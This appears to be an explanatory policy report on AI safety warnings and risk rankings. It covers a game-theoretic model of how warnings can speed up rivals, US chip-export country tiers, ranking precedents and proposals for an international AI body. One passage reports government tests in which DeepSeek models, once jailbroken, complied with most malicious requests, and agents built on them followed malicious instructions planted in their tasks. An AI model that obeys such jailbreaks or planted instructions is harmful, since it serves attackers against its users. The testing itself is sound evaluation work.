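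In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Mosk's later results suggest that the gain in finding flaws was real too. But the partners received free credits and had good reason to put more staff on the search, so the model's skill may not explain the whole increase.

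### How a true warning can speed up a rival

When Anthropic warned defenders, it also told its competitors that it had built something they hadn't. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies this problem with a mathematical model of one AI lab, one rival, and defenders who can protect themselves if someone warns them. Events happen in this order:

1. The lab tests its AI and may find proof of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research has reached an important milestone, which the rival cannot see. Call a lab that has reached it "advanced".
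2. If the lab has proof, it decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing costs something, for instance in outside checks.
3. If the lab warns, defenders act, and an accident becomes less likely.
4. The rival sees either the warning or silence. It then keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up.

A warning about one lab's model gives a rival reasons both to slow down and to speed up. It shows that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive, because the rival would also suffer from an industry-wide accident. But tests produce dangerous results more often in advanced projects, so the lab is probably further ahead than the rival thought, and catching up is worth more.

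| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q | Chance that a lab with proof of danger is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How sure the rival must be that the lab is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.4 |
| K_H | What an advanced lab loses if the rival speeds up | 3 |
| K_L | What any other lab loses if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| C | Highest possible cost of a warning; every cost from 0 to C is equally likely | 10 |
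| b | The lab's benefit from warning, before costs | varies |
| b† | The value of b from which the rival always speeds up after a warning | 4.6 |

The value of u depends on what the rival gains and loses by speeding up. Suppose the rival gains 10 if the lab is advanced and nothing otherwise, and loses 2 either way, plus another 2 once the danger is certain. When the danger is certain, speeding up is worthwhile if the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 40%, because 40% of 10 is 4, the total loss.

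Now suppose b is 2.3. If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced labs would warn as often as the others, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs. That is above 40%, so the rival would want to speed up. But if the rival always sped up, an advanced lab would gain at most 2.3 from a warning and lose 3, so no advanced lab would warn, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In the only stable outcome, the rival speeds up just often enough that exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves it indifferent between speeding up and not.

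The formula for the threshold is

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 4.6

Below the threshold, the rival speeds up after a fraction b/b† of warnings, which is 2.3/4.6, or half. An advanced lab then warns if its cost is below 2.3 − (0.5 × 3) = 0.8, which happens 8% of the time. Any other lab warns if its cost is below 2.3 − (0.5 × 1) = 1.8, which happens 18% of the time. Of 1,000 labs with proof of danger, 600 are advanced, and 48 of them warn. Of the other 400, 72 warn. Advanced labs issue 48 of the 120 warnings, or 40%, which matches the required share.

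The table repeats the calculation for larger benefits. The last column uses Ding's illustrative figures, in which a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's decision to speed up raises it by 4.

| Benefit b | Warnings per 1,000 labs with proof | Rival's belief that the lab is advanced | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk per warning |
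| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 120 | 40% | 60 (half) | −1 point |
| 3.45 | 180 | 40% | 135 (three-quarters) | 0 |
| 4.6 | 240 | 40% | 240 (all) | +1 point |

Suppose a government subsidises warnings, raising b from 2.3 to 3.45. It gets 50% more warnings, all of them true, and the share from advanced labs stays at 40%. But the rival now speeds up more than twice as often, which cancels the whole safety benefit. An official who checked only the warnings would miss this and call the subsidy a success. With these numbers, accident risk is lowest when b is 1.725, where fewer labs warn than before the subsidy.

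The results are better if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the lab. Such a lab bears the cost of the warning and loses money if the rival speeds up, so it will warn only if it expects the accident risk to fall overall. Its willingness to warn is therefore evidence that warning makes people safer. An outside reward removes this reassurance, and Ding counts publicity as one.

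### Telling defenders in private

Suppose the lab can also report to defenders confidentially, so that the rival never finds out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so the lab's benefit is 2.0 instead of 2.3. An advanced lab gains 0.3 by going public and loses 3 if the rival speeds up, so it is indifferent between the two kinds of report when the rival speeds up 10% of the time.

According to Ding's result, the rival settles there. It speeds up after 10% of public warnings instead of 50%. The share of advanced labs that report rises from 8% to 20%, with about half of those reporting privately. The share of other labs that warn rises from 18% to 22%, all still in public. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 40%. If it fell below that, the rival would stop reacting, and advanced labs would have no reason to report privately.

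In Ding's numerical example, adding a private channel cuts the rival's reaction from 61% of public warnings to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Replacing public warnings with a private channel is riskier, because the public warnings would do more good if the private channel reached too few defenders.

In practice, private channels leak. Anthropic sent the details of unpatched flaws privately to the people who could fix them, but the March leak exposed the model's existence before the company was ready. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was also a launch partner, and a competitor that can use the model learns far more about Anthropic's progress than it would from a warning.

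### What the result depends on

The rival's belief stays at 40% only if an advanced lab loses more than other labs when the rival speeds up, which is plausible because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to protect. If every lab lost the same amount, advanced labs would warn as often as the others, and with these numbers the rival would speed up after every warning. The belief also stays steady only if the rival has a single break-even point. If there are many possible rivals with different costs, their belief rises somewhat as the reward for warning rises, but by less than if they reacted at a fixed rate.

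The lab's lead also has to be small enough for the rival to close. If the rival concludes that it can't catch up, news of progress will discourage it, and a warning will slow the race. The rival must also have been planning to go slower than it could before the warning. Leading AI companies may already be using all the money and computing power they can get, in which case a warning might change what they work on but not how fast they go.

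Two further assumptions fit the Mythos case badly. In Ding's model, a warning reveals nothing directly about the lab's progress, but Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning, so competitors didn't need to infer that it was ahead. The model also excludes hype by assuming that a warning always comes with proof, so a lab can't fake or exaggerate the danger.

The evidence that rivals behave this way is thin. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving defenders access shortly after April 7, but the programme had been running since February, and we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI has also said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that news of a rival's progress can redirect a lab's work,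 but the news was not a safety warning.

### Was it "fear-based marketing"?

Ding notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview. The phrase could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that Anthropic profited from the warning, that an honest company would have warned people differently, or that Anthropic wanted sales more than safety. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

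Independent tests showed that the danger Anthropic described was real. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave it 57.2 on a test of writing working attacks, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. But the British test networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded bank. Some of the alarm in April probably went further than the evidence.

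Anthropic surely benefited from the publicity. The Federal Reserve's chair had described its product to the country's most important bankers as something to take seriously, and some of the largest software companies had started using it. But Anthropic also kept its best model off the market and gave away valuable computing time. Only nine weeks after the announcement, however, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards. If Anthropic was short of computing power, limiting access may also have lost it few sales. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on its revenue.

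*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a defence of the restricted release. It models a contest over software flaws in which attackers need only find a flaw and write an attack, while defenders must find it, write a fix, test it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a new AI model at the same time, attackers keep this advantage. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help either. Defenders do best when they get it first, and in the researchers' calculations so does the lab, even after counting the cost of delayed sales.

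The estimates of what each side can do with AI come from a panel of language models, so they deserve little weight, but the basic argument is sound. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model.

The argument justifies giving defenders access first but not issuing a press release, because defenders could have had the same head start if Anthropic had told only them. Anthropic could reply that the March leak had already ruled out secrecy, and that a public warning reaches the thousands of companies that were not partners. Both points are reasonable, but the publicity needs this separate defence, and nobody has yet shown how many other companies improved their security because of the publicity.

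Motives are the hardest part to judge. Altman is a competitor with his own reasons to play down Anthropic's achievement, and if restricting a model's release and warning about its risks is marketing, OpenAI has done it too. OpenAI has rated its own models as dangerous and restricted access to them. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because of concerns about misuse (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

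A warning can be true, useful and good for sales at once, so enjoying the attention would not make Anthropic's warning dishonest. The motive still matters, because a company that gets publicity from a warning may issue one even when the harm from competitors' reactions outweighs the safety benefit. The accusation that Anthropic invented the risk is wrong, but a developer's alarm about its own model is not proof of self-sacrifice.

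### What markets reward

Event studies of AI releases show what investors value, but they measure reactions to new capabilities rather than to warnings. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models, to estimate how closely each company's share price follows growth in AI use. Around releases by the leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. The gap fell to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant, after adjusting for other known influences on share prices. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

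Investors therefore seem to reward frontier AI progress, and much of the measurable reward goes to companies other than the developer. The fall in cybersecurity shares in March looks like the same reaction in reverse, with investors marking down companies they expected better AI to hurt.

Bond markets might reveal whether investors fear catastrophe. If people expected either extinction or extreme abundance, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. According to Björkegren, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, by a total of 1.5 percentage points.

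Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases, about half of them open-weight models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, with almost no effect overall. A model's performance made no meaningful difference, which is some evidence that investors weren't pricing in danger. If they had been, the most capable models should have moved yields most.

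The estimates are fragile. Each measurement covers the 15 trading days before and after a release, so the 47 windows add up to 1,457 trading days, about twice as many as the whole period contained. Most days therefore count towards several releases, and Björkegren's regressions separate the overlapping effects by assuming that they add together. Companies may also time their releases around other news.

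To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers would need to compare releases with similar gains in capability but different risk tiers. As with safety grades, this is hardly possible yet because Anthropic and OpenAI have no share prices. Once Anthropic's shares trade, researchers will be able to see whether investors treat its next rating of a model as unusually dangerous as a reason to buy or to sell.

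## Ranking countries: reform, manipulation and retaliation

AI developers assign risk tiers to their own models, but no international body assigns AI risk tiers to countries. The closest equivalents are US export rules, which sort countries mainly by how likely they are to pass advanced chips on to China, and research indices, which score countries' laws and institutions. Unlike the FATF's grey list, neither is based on governments assessing each other against shared standards.

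### What sorts countries today

The research indices mostly give higher scores for preparation. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) scores 40 countries on six pillars, including safety laws, research and preparation for existential risks. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences publish it, according to ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association. The related *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) sorts 40 countries into three tiers by the quality of their AI governance. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and measures how well they protect human rights as AI spreads (EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes its method). Oxford Insights, a consultancy, ranks governments by how ready they are to use and govern AI.

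A low score on these indices doesn't mean a country is dangerous. A country where nobody trains AI models would probably score badly because it would have no AI laws or safety institute. The United States came first in the AI safety index, ahead of the United Kingdom and China, although American companies build many of the models that people worry about most.

Governments notice their scores. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* presents the rank as an achievement. Oxford Insights writes in its *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a benchmark, though as the publisher it has an interest in saying so. According to CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, countries with high scores tend to have clear national AI strategies. A government that wants a higher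 rank can therefore start by publishing a strategy.

| What sorts countries | Publisher | What it measures | Legal consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three export tiers (2025) | US Commerce Department | Closeness to the United States and risk of smuggling | Caps on AI chips, which never came into force |
| Five-country rule (2026) | US Commerce Department | Risk that chips will end up in China | Exporters of AI chips need a licence |
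| "Countries of concern", at first only China | US Treasury | Whether American money could help a rival build military technology | Ban on some investments in AI and chips, duty to report others |
| AI safety index | Chinese research groups | Laws, institutions and research on AI safety | None |
| Responsible AI index | Global Center on AI Governance | Protection of human rights | None |
| Government readiness index | Oxford Insights | Ability of governments to use and govern AI | None |

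### Three tiers that never took effect

The most ambitious official sorting of countries was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. Nearly all other countries were placed in a middle tier.

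Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. A company could buy about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. Large American cloud providers could put at most 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25% in all of them together.

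The tiers reflected more than risk. The Carnegie analysts considered smuggling risks low in Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, but the rule put all four in the middle tier. The analysts describe the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, selling it and using it as leverage in negotiations. A government therefore could not tell from its tier whether the United States distrusted its customs service or did not consider it one of its closest allies.

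The rule formally took effect the day it was announced, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), but companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The caps therefore never limited anyone's imports, and any response to them by governments and investors in those four months was to the label or to a law they expected.

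### What the middle tier said and did

Poland's complaints show that a country can object to a label even when the limit attached to it has no immediate effect. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, said Poland was using less than 10% of its new chip allowance, so the cap would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next. He still called it a long-term problem, and the Polish embassy in Washington asked the administration for an explanation (Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025)). The public broadcaster's headline put the country "alongside Mongolia, Nigeria" (Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025)). Some of the concern was reasonable, because Poland might need more chips in later years, but the comparison with Mongolia had nothing to do with chips.

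The rule also split the European Union, with 10 members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. Members of the European Parliament objected that this divided the single market (European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025)). On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". India and Israel also complained, according to the Carnegie analysts.

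These governments mostly lobbied. The rule gave them little reason to do anything else, because it did not describe any way for a country to move from the middle tier to the top one, although a middle-tier government could earn a higher cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. A grey-listed country, by contrast, can leave the list by completing its action plan.

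Malaysia, where the data-centre industry is growing fast, did change its conduct. By March 2025 its government was reportedly tracking shipments of Nvidia chips after pressure from Washington (Lim (2025), in *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*). In July it began to require permits for exporting advanced AI chips or shipping them through the country, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* notes that the requirement applies wherever the chips were made. But the US had dropped the tiers two months earlier. The more likely cause of the permit requirement is a draft US rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand, which the press had reported about a week before. Malaysia seems to have responded to the threat of a restriction that it could still avoid.

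The think tank CSIS instead predicted, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, that middle-tier countries would turn to open-source AI, where China would be the main supplier. Four months was too short to test this prediction, and any later growth in the use of Chinese models would be hard to attribute to a rule that the US government had abandoned.

In explaining the repeal, BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". This is an official admission that the ranking itself harmed diplomatic relations, although it came from an administration that was glad to criticise its predecessor. American companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, and Nvidia called it misguided. It's impossible to say how much the complaints from abroad contributed to the repeal.

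### What investors did

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 2% on January 13, 2025, amid new US limits on AI exports under the AI Diffusion Rule (Gülen (2025), *Nvidia stock slides 2% amid new AI export limits*). An index of chip companies fell 0.4%, and the memory maker Micron fell 4.3% (iTiger's *Biden's Latest AI Rules Sink Chip Stocks*). The gap of about 1.6 points between Nvidia and the index is well within the normal daily movement of Nvidia's shares. In its regulatory filing on the rule, Nvidia named the affected products but gave no financial warning (TrendForce's *NVIDIA's SEC Filing Highlights U.S. AI Diffusion Rule's Impact on B200, GB200* (2025)).

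The losses were larger in Malaysia. By January 16 the country's main share index had fallen close to 5% since the start of the year, while the companies that build or supply data centres had fallen much further (EdgeProp's *Data centre proxy stocks decline, experts warn against early bottom fishing*):

| Company | Change since January 1, 2025 | Gap to the market's fall of about 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
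| Gamuda, construction | −10% | −5 points |
| YTL Power, Nvidia's partner | −14.5% | −9.5 points |
| VSTECS, technology distributor | −18% | −13 points |
| Mah Sing, property | −19.5% | −14.5 points |
| MN Holdings, power works | −24% | −19 points |

These gaps are too large to be ordinary noise in all five companies at once, but they cover about two weeks, and the press had reported the plan several days before the announcement. The shares had also risen sharply in 2024, so some investors may have been taking profits. JPMorgan estimated that tighter restrictions could affect two-thirds of Malaysia's planned four gigawatts of data centres (Free Malaysia Today's *Data centre theme losing its lustre, says JP Morgan* (2025)). Maybank analysts put the loss in construction shares at 7.48 billion ringgit, about $1.7 billion, and the fall in the construction index at 12.4%, without dating the fall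 or adjusting it for the market. But they stayed positive about the industry because data centres were a small part of most large builders' orders (Focus Malaysia's *US AI data centre regulations spark sell-down in Malaysian construction stocks* (2025)).

Investors priced in a cap that never took effect. Their reaction was understandable, because in January nobody could be sure that the next administration would drop the rule. One analyst told EdgeProp that a reversal was unlikely.

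News of a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand had a similar but smaller effect. On July 7, 2025, Gamuda's shares fell as much as 5.3% after the news and closed down 2.75%, while the market lost 0.82% (EdgeProp's *Malaysian tech stocks, builders fall*). Part of the drop may have been due to a deadline in the tariff dispute with Washington, which was two days away.

### Five countries at "unacceptable risk"

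In November 2026 the Commerce Department removed most of the Diffusion rule from its regulations and introduced a shorter list of countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with American headquarters (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The department said there was an "unacceptable risk" that chips sent there would be diverted. This is the closest thing to an official list of countries by AI risk, though it covers only the risk of diversion and the country that sells the chips is the only judge.

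BIS announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. On November 17, YTL Power's shares fell nearly 10%, and several suppliers in Japan and Taiwan fell more than 5% (Latiff and Kok 2026, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*). Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over chips diverted to China, so investors already expected trouble for the region's data centres. The rule did not name Japan or Taiwan, so the losses there seem to reflect investors' expectations of fewer orders.

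Singapore's ministries replied that they took the country's international reputation seriously and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws. Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rule, investigated alleged re-exports and prepared to notify 117 data centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Its trade minister said operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Neither government announced retaliation.

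Investors became choosier but did not leave. In Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), a property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's boom, said that projects with many Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. A former project manager thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built. The rating agency Fitch also expects investment to slow and become more selective, according to The Star's *US chip curbs will slow Asia data-center investment, Fitch says* (2026). These forecasts date from the first ten days, when the rule was already in force, so most of the expected loss comes from the law.

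### Doing Business: reform and manipulation

Governments have responded most visibly to the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which had no legal force. From 2003 the *Doing Business* reports measured how easy it was to start a company, get a building permit or pay taxes. From 2005 the Bank combined these measures into a single ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, used reform records and press coverage to argue that being ranked pushed governments to change their rules, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their rank. Their experiment with American portfolio managers suggested that the ranking could influence professional investors, though it recorded the managers' answers rather than actual investments.

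Prime Minister Narendra Modi made India's place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking a national goal, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The Bank measured only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere did not count. Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development argued in 2018 that changes in the Bank's method, not reforms, explained India's rise up to that point. Both may have contributed, since India did simplify its rules.

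It is unclear how much countries gained by climbing the ranking. Jayasuriya (2011), a World Bank working paper, found that a better rank was associated with more foreign investment in the average country, but found no significant relation among developing countries alone. Governments may have made reforms to attract investors who paid little attention to the ranking.

The Bank abolished the ranking because its data had been manipulated internally. China would have come 85th in the 2018 edition, but staff changed its data on three topics and it came 78th, the same place as the year before. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior leaders, including Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had put pressure on staff. Georgieva denied wrongdoing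 and kept her later job as head of the International Monetary Fund. An earlier review had found irregularities in the 2020 data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and Azerbaijan's published rank was six places too low. The replacement, *Business Ready*, scores countries by topic but does not rank them overall.

China's seven-place gain came from less than one point on a 100-point scale. Many countries had almost equal scores, so a tiny change in the data could move a country past several others. An AI index with 40 countries would have fewer near-ties, but much of its evidence would be more subjective than the number of days needed to register a company. An international body that ranked countries by AI risk would probably depend on the largest AI powers for money, staff and access to information.

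### The trafficking reports

The US State Department has graded countries on their efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. It puts the worst performers in Tier 3, where they can lose some American aid, although the president often waives the penalty. Countries at risk of falling into Tier 3 are placed on a watch list one level above it.

*Scorecard Diplomacy* (Kelley, 2017) argues that the grades in the State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report work mainly through reputation. American diplomats discuss each grade with the country's government, suggest specific laws, sometimes pay for training, and return the next year with a new grade. Kelley's evidence includes leaked diplomatic cables that record how officials reacted. Earlier work with Simmons compared countries in the report with those the State Department had left out, partly for lack of information. Countries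 were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they were in the report, and being on the watch list increased the chance. Japan went on the watch list in June 2004, adopted an action plan that December and changed its criminal code a year after the listing.

As with the grey list, the best evidence concerns new laws, and data on trafficking are too poor to show how many victims these laws protected. Diplomacy has also affected the grades. Reuters reported in 2015 that the State Department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats over 17 countries and prevailed in only three cases. Malaysia moved out of Tier 3 that year while it was negotiating a Pacific trade agreement with the United States. The department denied that politics had influenced the grades.

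Any list that a single government publishes has a serious problem, because that government wants trade deals, military bases and votes from the countries it grades. Under the Diffusion rule, Washington also could not separate its judgment of a country's safety from its interest in selling American chips there. Unlike the chip tiers, the trafficking reports let a government see which law to pass and expect a better grade for passing it.

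### Retaliation

American allies in the middle tier complained about their ranking, while China has responded to US lists with its own restrictions. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon expanded its 1260H list of Chinese military companies to 188 names (The Next Web, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, 2026). On June 22, China announced measures against 56 American entities (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026).

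China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 10 companies, including the drone maker Red Cat and the mining company USA Rare Earth. The ban also covers anyone in a third country who would pass such goods on from China. The finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing products made by 46 entities, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing's defence business and Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous aircraft. American-funded companies operating in China are exempt.

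The law firm calls the measures "likely" a response to the Pentagon's list. This is a good inference, because China acted two weeks after the list was expanded and eight days before the Pentagon's procurement ban took effect, and its finance ministry chose the same kind of restriction. However, China had already sanctioned several of the 46 over arms sales to Taiwan, so it had another reason to target them and may have had the names ready.

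China's measures mostly targeted defence businesses, which already sold very little in China, and rare-earth producers that were trying to become independent of it. They did not restrict American consumer technology or biotechnology companies, although the Pentagon had added Chinese ones to its list. Arnold & Porter suggest that Beijing wanted to avoid serious escalation. The immediate economic damage was therefore probably small, but a list can draw a much larger response when relations are worse.

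### Warnings about Chinese models

The US government has also warned the public about AI models by their country of origin. On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers planted in their tasks. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, which makes the findings easier to trust than a secret assessment, even though the tester works for a rival government.

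Adoption does not appear to have fallen. The Center itself reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January of that year. Over a year later, on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that were still adopting Chinese models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs cited Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples and found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well.

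Adoption might have grown faster without the 2025 warning, so its growth doesn't prove that the warning had no effect. Comparing downloads just before and after the warning wouldn't isolate its effect either, because DeepSeek had released a new model and cut its prices by more than half the previous day. But the House chairs' findings make a large loss of customers unlikely.

A plausible reason for the weak response is that a company running a downloaded model on its own servers sends no data to China and can add its own safeguards, so many of the government's warnings would not seem to apply. Companies also faced no penalty for ignoring the warnings. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If companies begin to expect such a law, those with federal contracts would probably drop the models first, while a food-delivery service would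 have less reason to. It is too early to tell whether the November report has had that effect.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent of the FATF

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The plan would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country should oversee AI development.
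2. The organisation checks whether each country's regulators meet the standards. It does not inspect individual companies or models.
3. Members ban imports of goods that contain AI, or that producers made with its help, from countries without a certificate.
4. Members may also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

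The proposal borrows the FATF's practice of assessing whole jurisdictions, but its penalties are heavier, because a country without a certificate would lose access to markets by law. An announcement effect would add to this, for instance if investors avoided a country likely to fail its assessment.

Other proposals rely on similar incentives. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a body, modelled partly on the FATF, that would set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency backed by an agreement on chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would join because members could buy the chips they need to train advanced models.

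The analogy holds only if private companies do what correspondent banks do after a grey-listing. A few AI companies are in a similar position. Nvidia dominates the sale of advanced chips, and a small number of cloud providers rent out much of the world's computing power.

Cloud providers are the better match, because they deal with their customers continuously and could slow or end service after a listing. The November 2026 rule already pushes them towards this role. It requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, to companies based in China. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, so operators now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, much as banks do.

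On November 24, 2026, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Within about a day, the Malaysian trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to Mustaffa. National supervisors pass FATF statements on to banks in a similar way.

A bank can refuse a country's future payments, but a chip maker can't take back chips it has already delivered. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips, retires 2,000 a year and normally buys 2,000 replacements. If a listing halves its purchases, it will still have 9,000 chips a year later. The listing would still penalize the country, but slowly, as it fell behind others that kept buying newer chips.

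*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a related gap, which is that an organisation running AI on its own computers does not depend on an intermediary such as a bank. Open-weight models widen the gap because a developer in an uncertified country can publish one for anyone to download. The import ban would also be far harder to enforce than a check on a bank transfer, because a customs officer would have trouble telling whether a factory had used AI to design a shipment of furniture.

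The leading powers would also have to accept such a body's judgments. The United States and China both belong to the FATF and undergo its evaluations. In 2016 the evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, but neither country has ever been on the grey list. The FATF can still do useful work in smaller countries because dirty money passes through many of them, but frontier AI is much more concentrated. Eight of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index are American or Chinese, counting Google DeepMind as part of its American parent. A body that could not criticise either country could say little about the most capable models.

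Neither the United States nor China seems eager to be criticised in a public ranking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, emphasising sharing the technology with poorer countries. A grading system would probably have to start with something both governments could tolerate, such as how well a country protects model weights from theft by criminals. Even then, the assessors would need access to security details that each government would rather keep from the other.

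## When publishing a risk ranking does more good than harm

Even if the United States and China let an outside body assess them, that body would still have to decide whether to publish its grades. It could send them privately to the governments instead, as American bank examiners have traditionally done with the scores they give banks. The case for publishing a risk list rests on four premises:

1. The list contains true information that is not widely known.
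2. Readers react in proportion to that information.
3. The ranked parties can improve and get off the list.
4. The costs fall on those responsible for the risk.

A list can be worth publishing even if one of these conditions fails. It can help customers avoid a dangerous product even if the maker never improves. Governments have reformed under pressure from the FATF's grey list, even though the facts behind it had usually been public for a long time. A list that is often wrong is much harder to defend.

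### How many entries are true

Suppose an assessor tests 200 AI developers, 10 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The list of flagged developers will then contain 9 dangerous developers and about 9.5 of the 190 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of the developers on it will be harmless. Even if the test caught all 10 dangerous developers, 49% of those listed would still be harmless, so the assessor has to reduce the number of false alarms to make the list much more accurate.

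False entries also cost more if customers are slow to come back. Suppose a harmless developer loses $10 million of sales a month and stays on the list for six months. If every customer returns on the day it is removed, the mistake costs it $60 million. But when countries leave the grey list, only part of the lost money returns. If half the developer's customers return at once and the rest two years later, it loses another $120 million, for a total of $180 million. The last two columns of the table show how much harm each true entry must prevent to make up for the false ones.

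| Harmless developers wrongly flagged | True entries | False entries | Share of entries that are true | Harm each true entry must prevent, if customers return at once | The same, if half return two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 83% | $13 million | $38 million |
| 2% | 9 | 3.8 | 70% | $25 million | $76 million |
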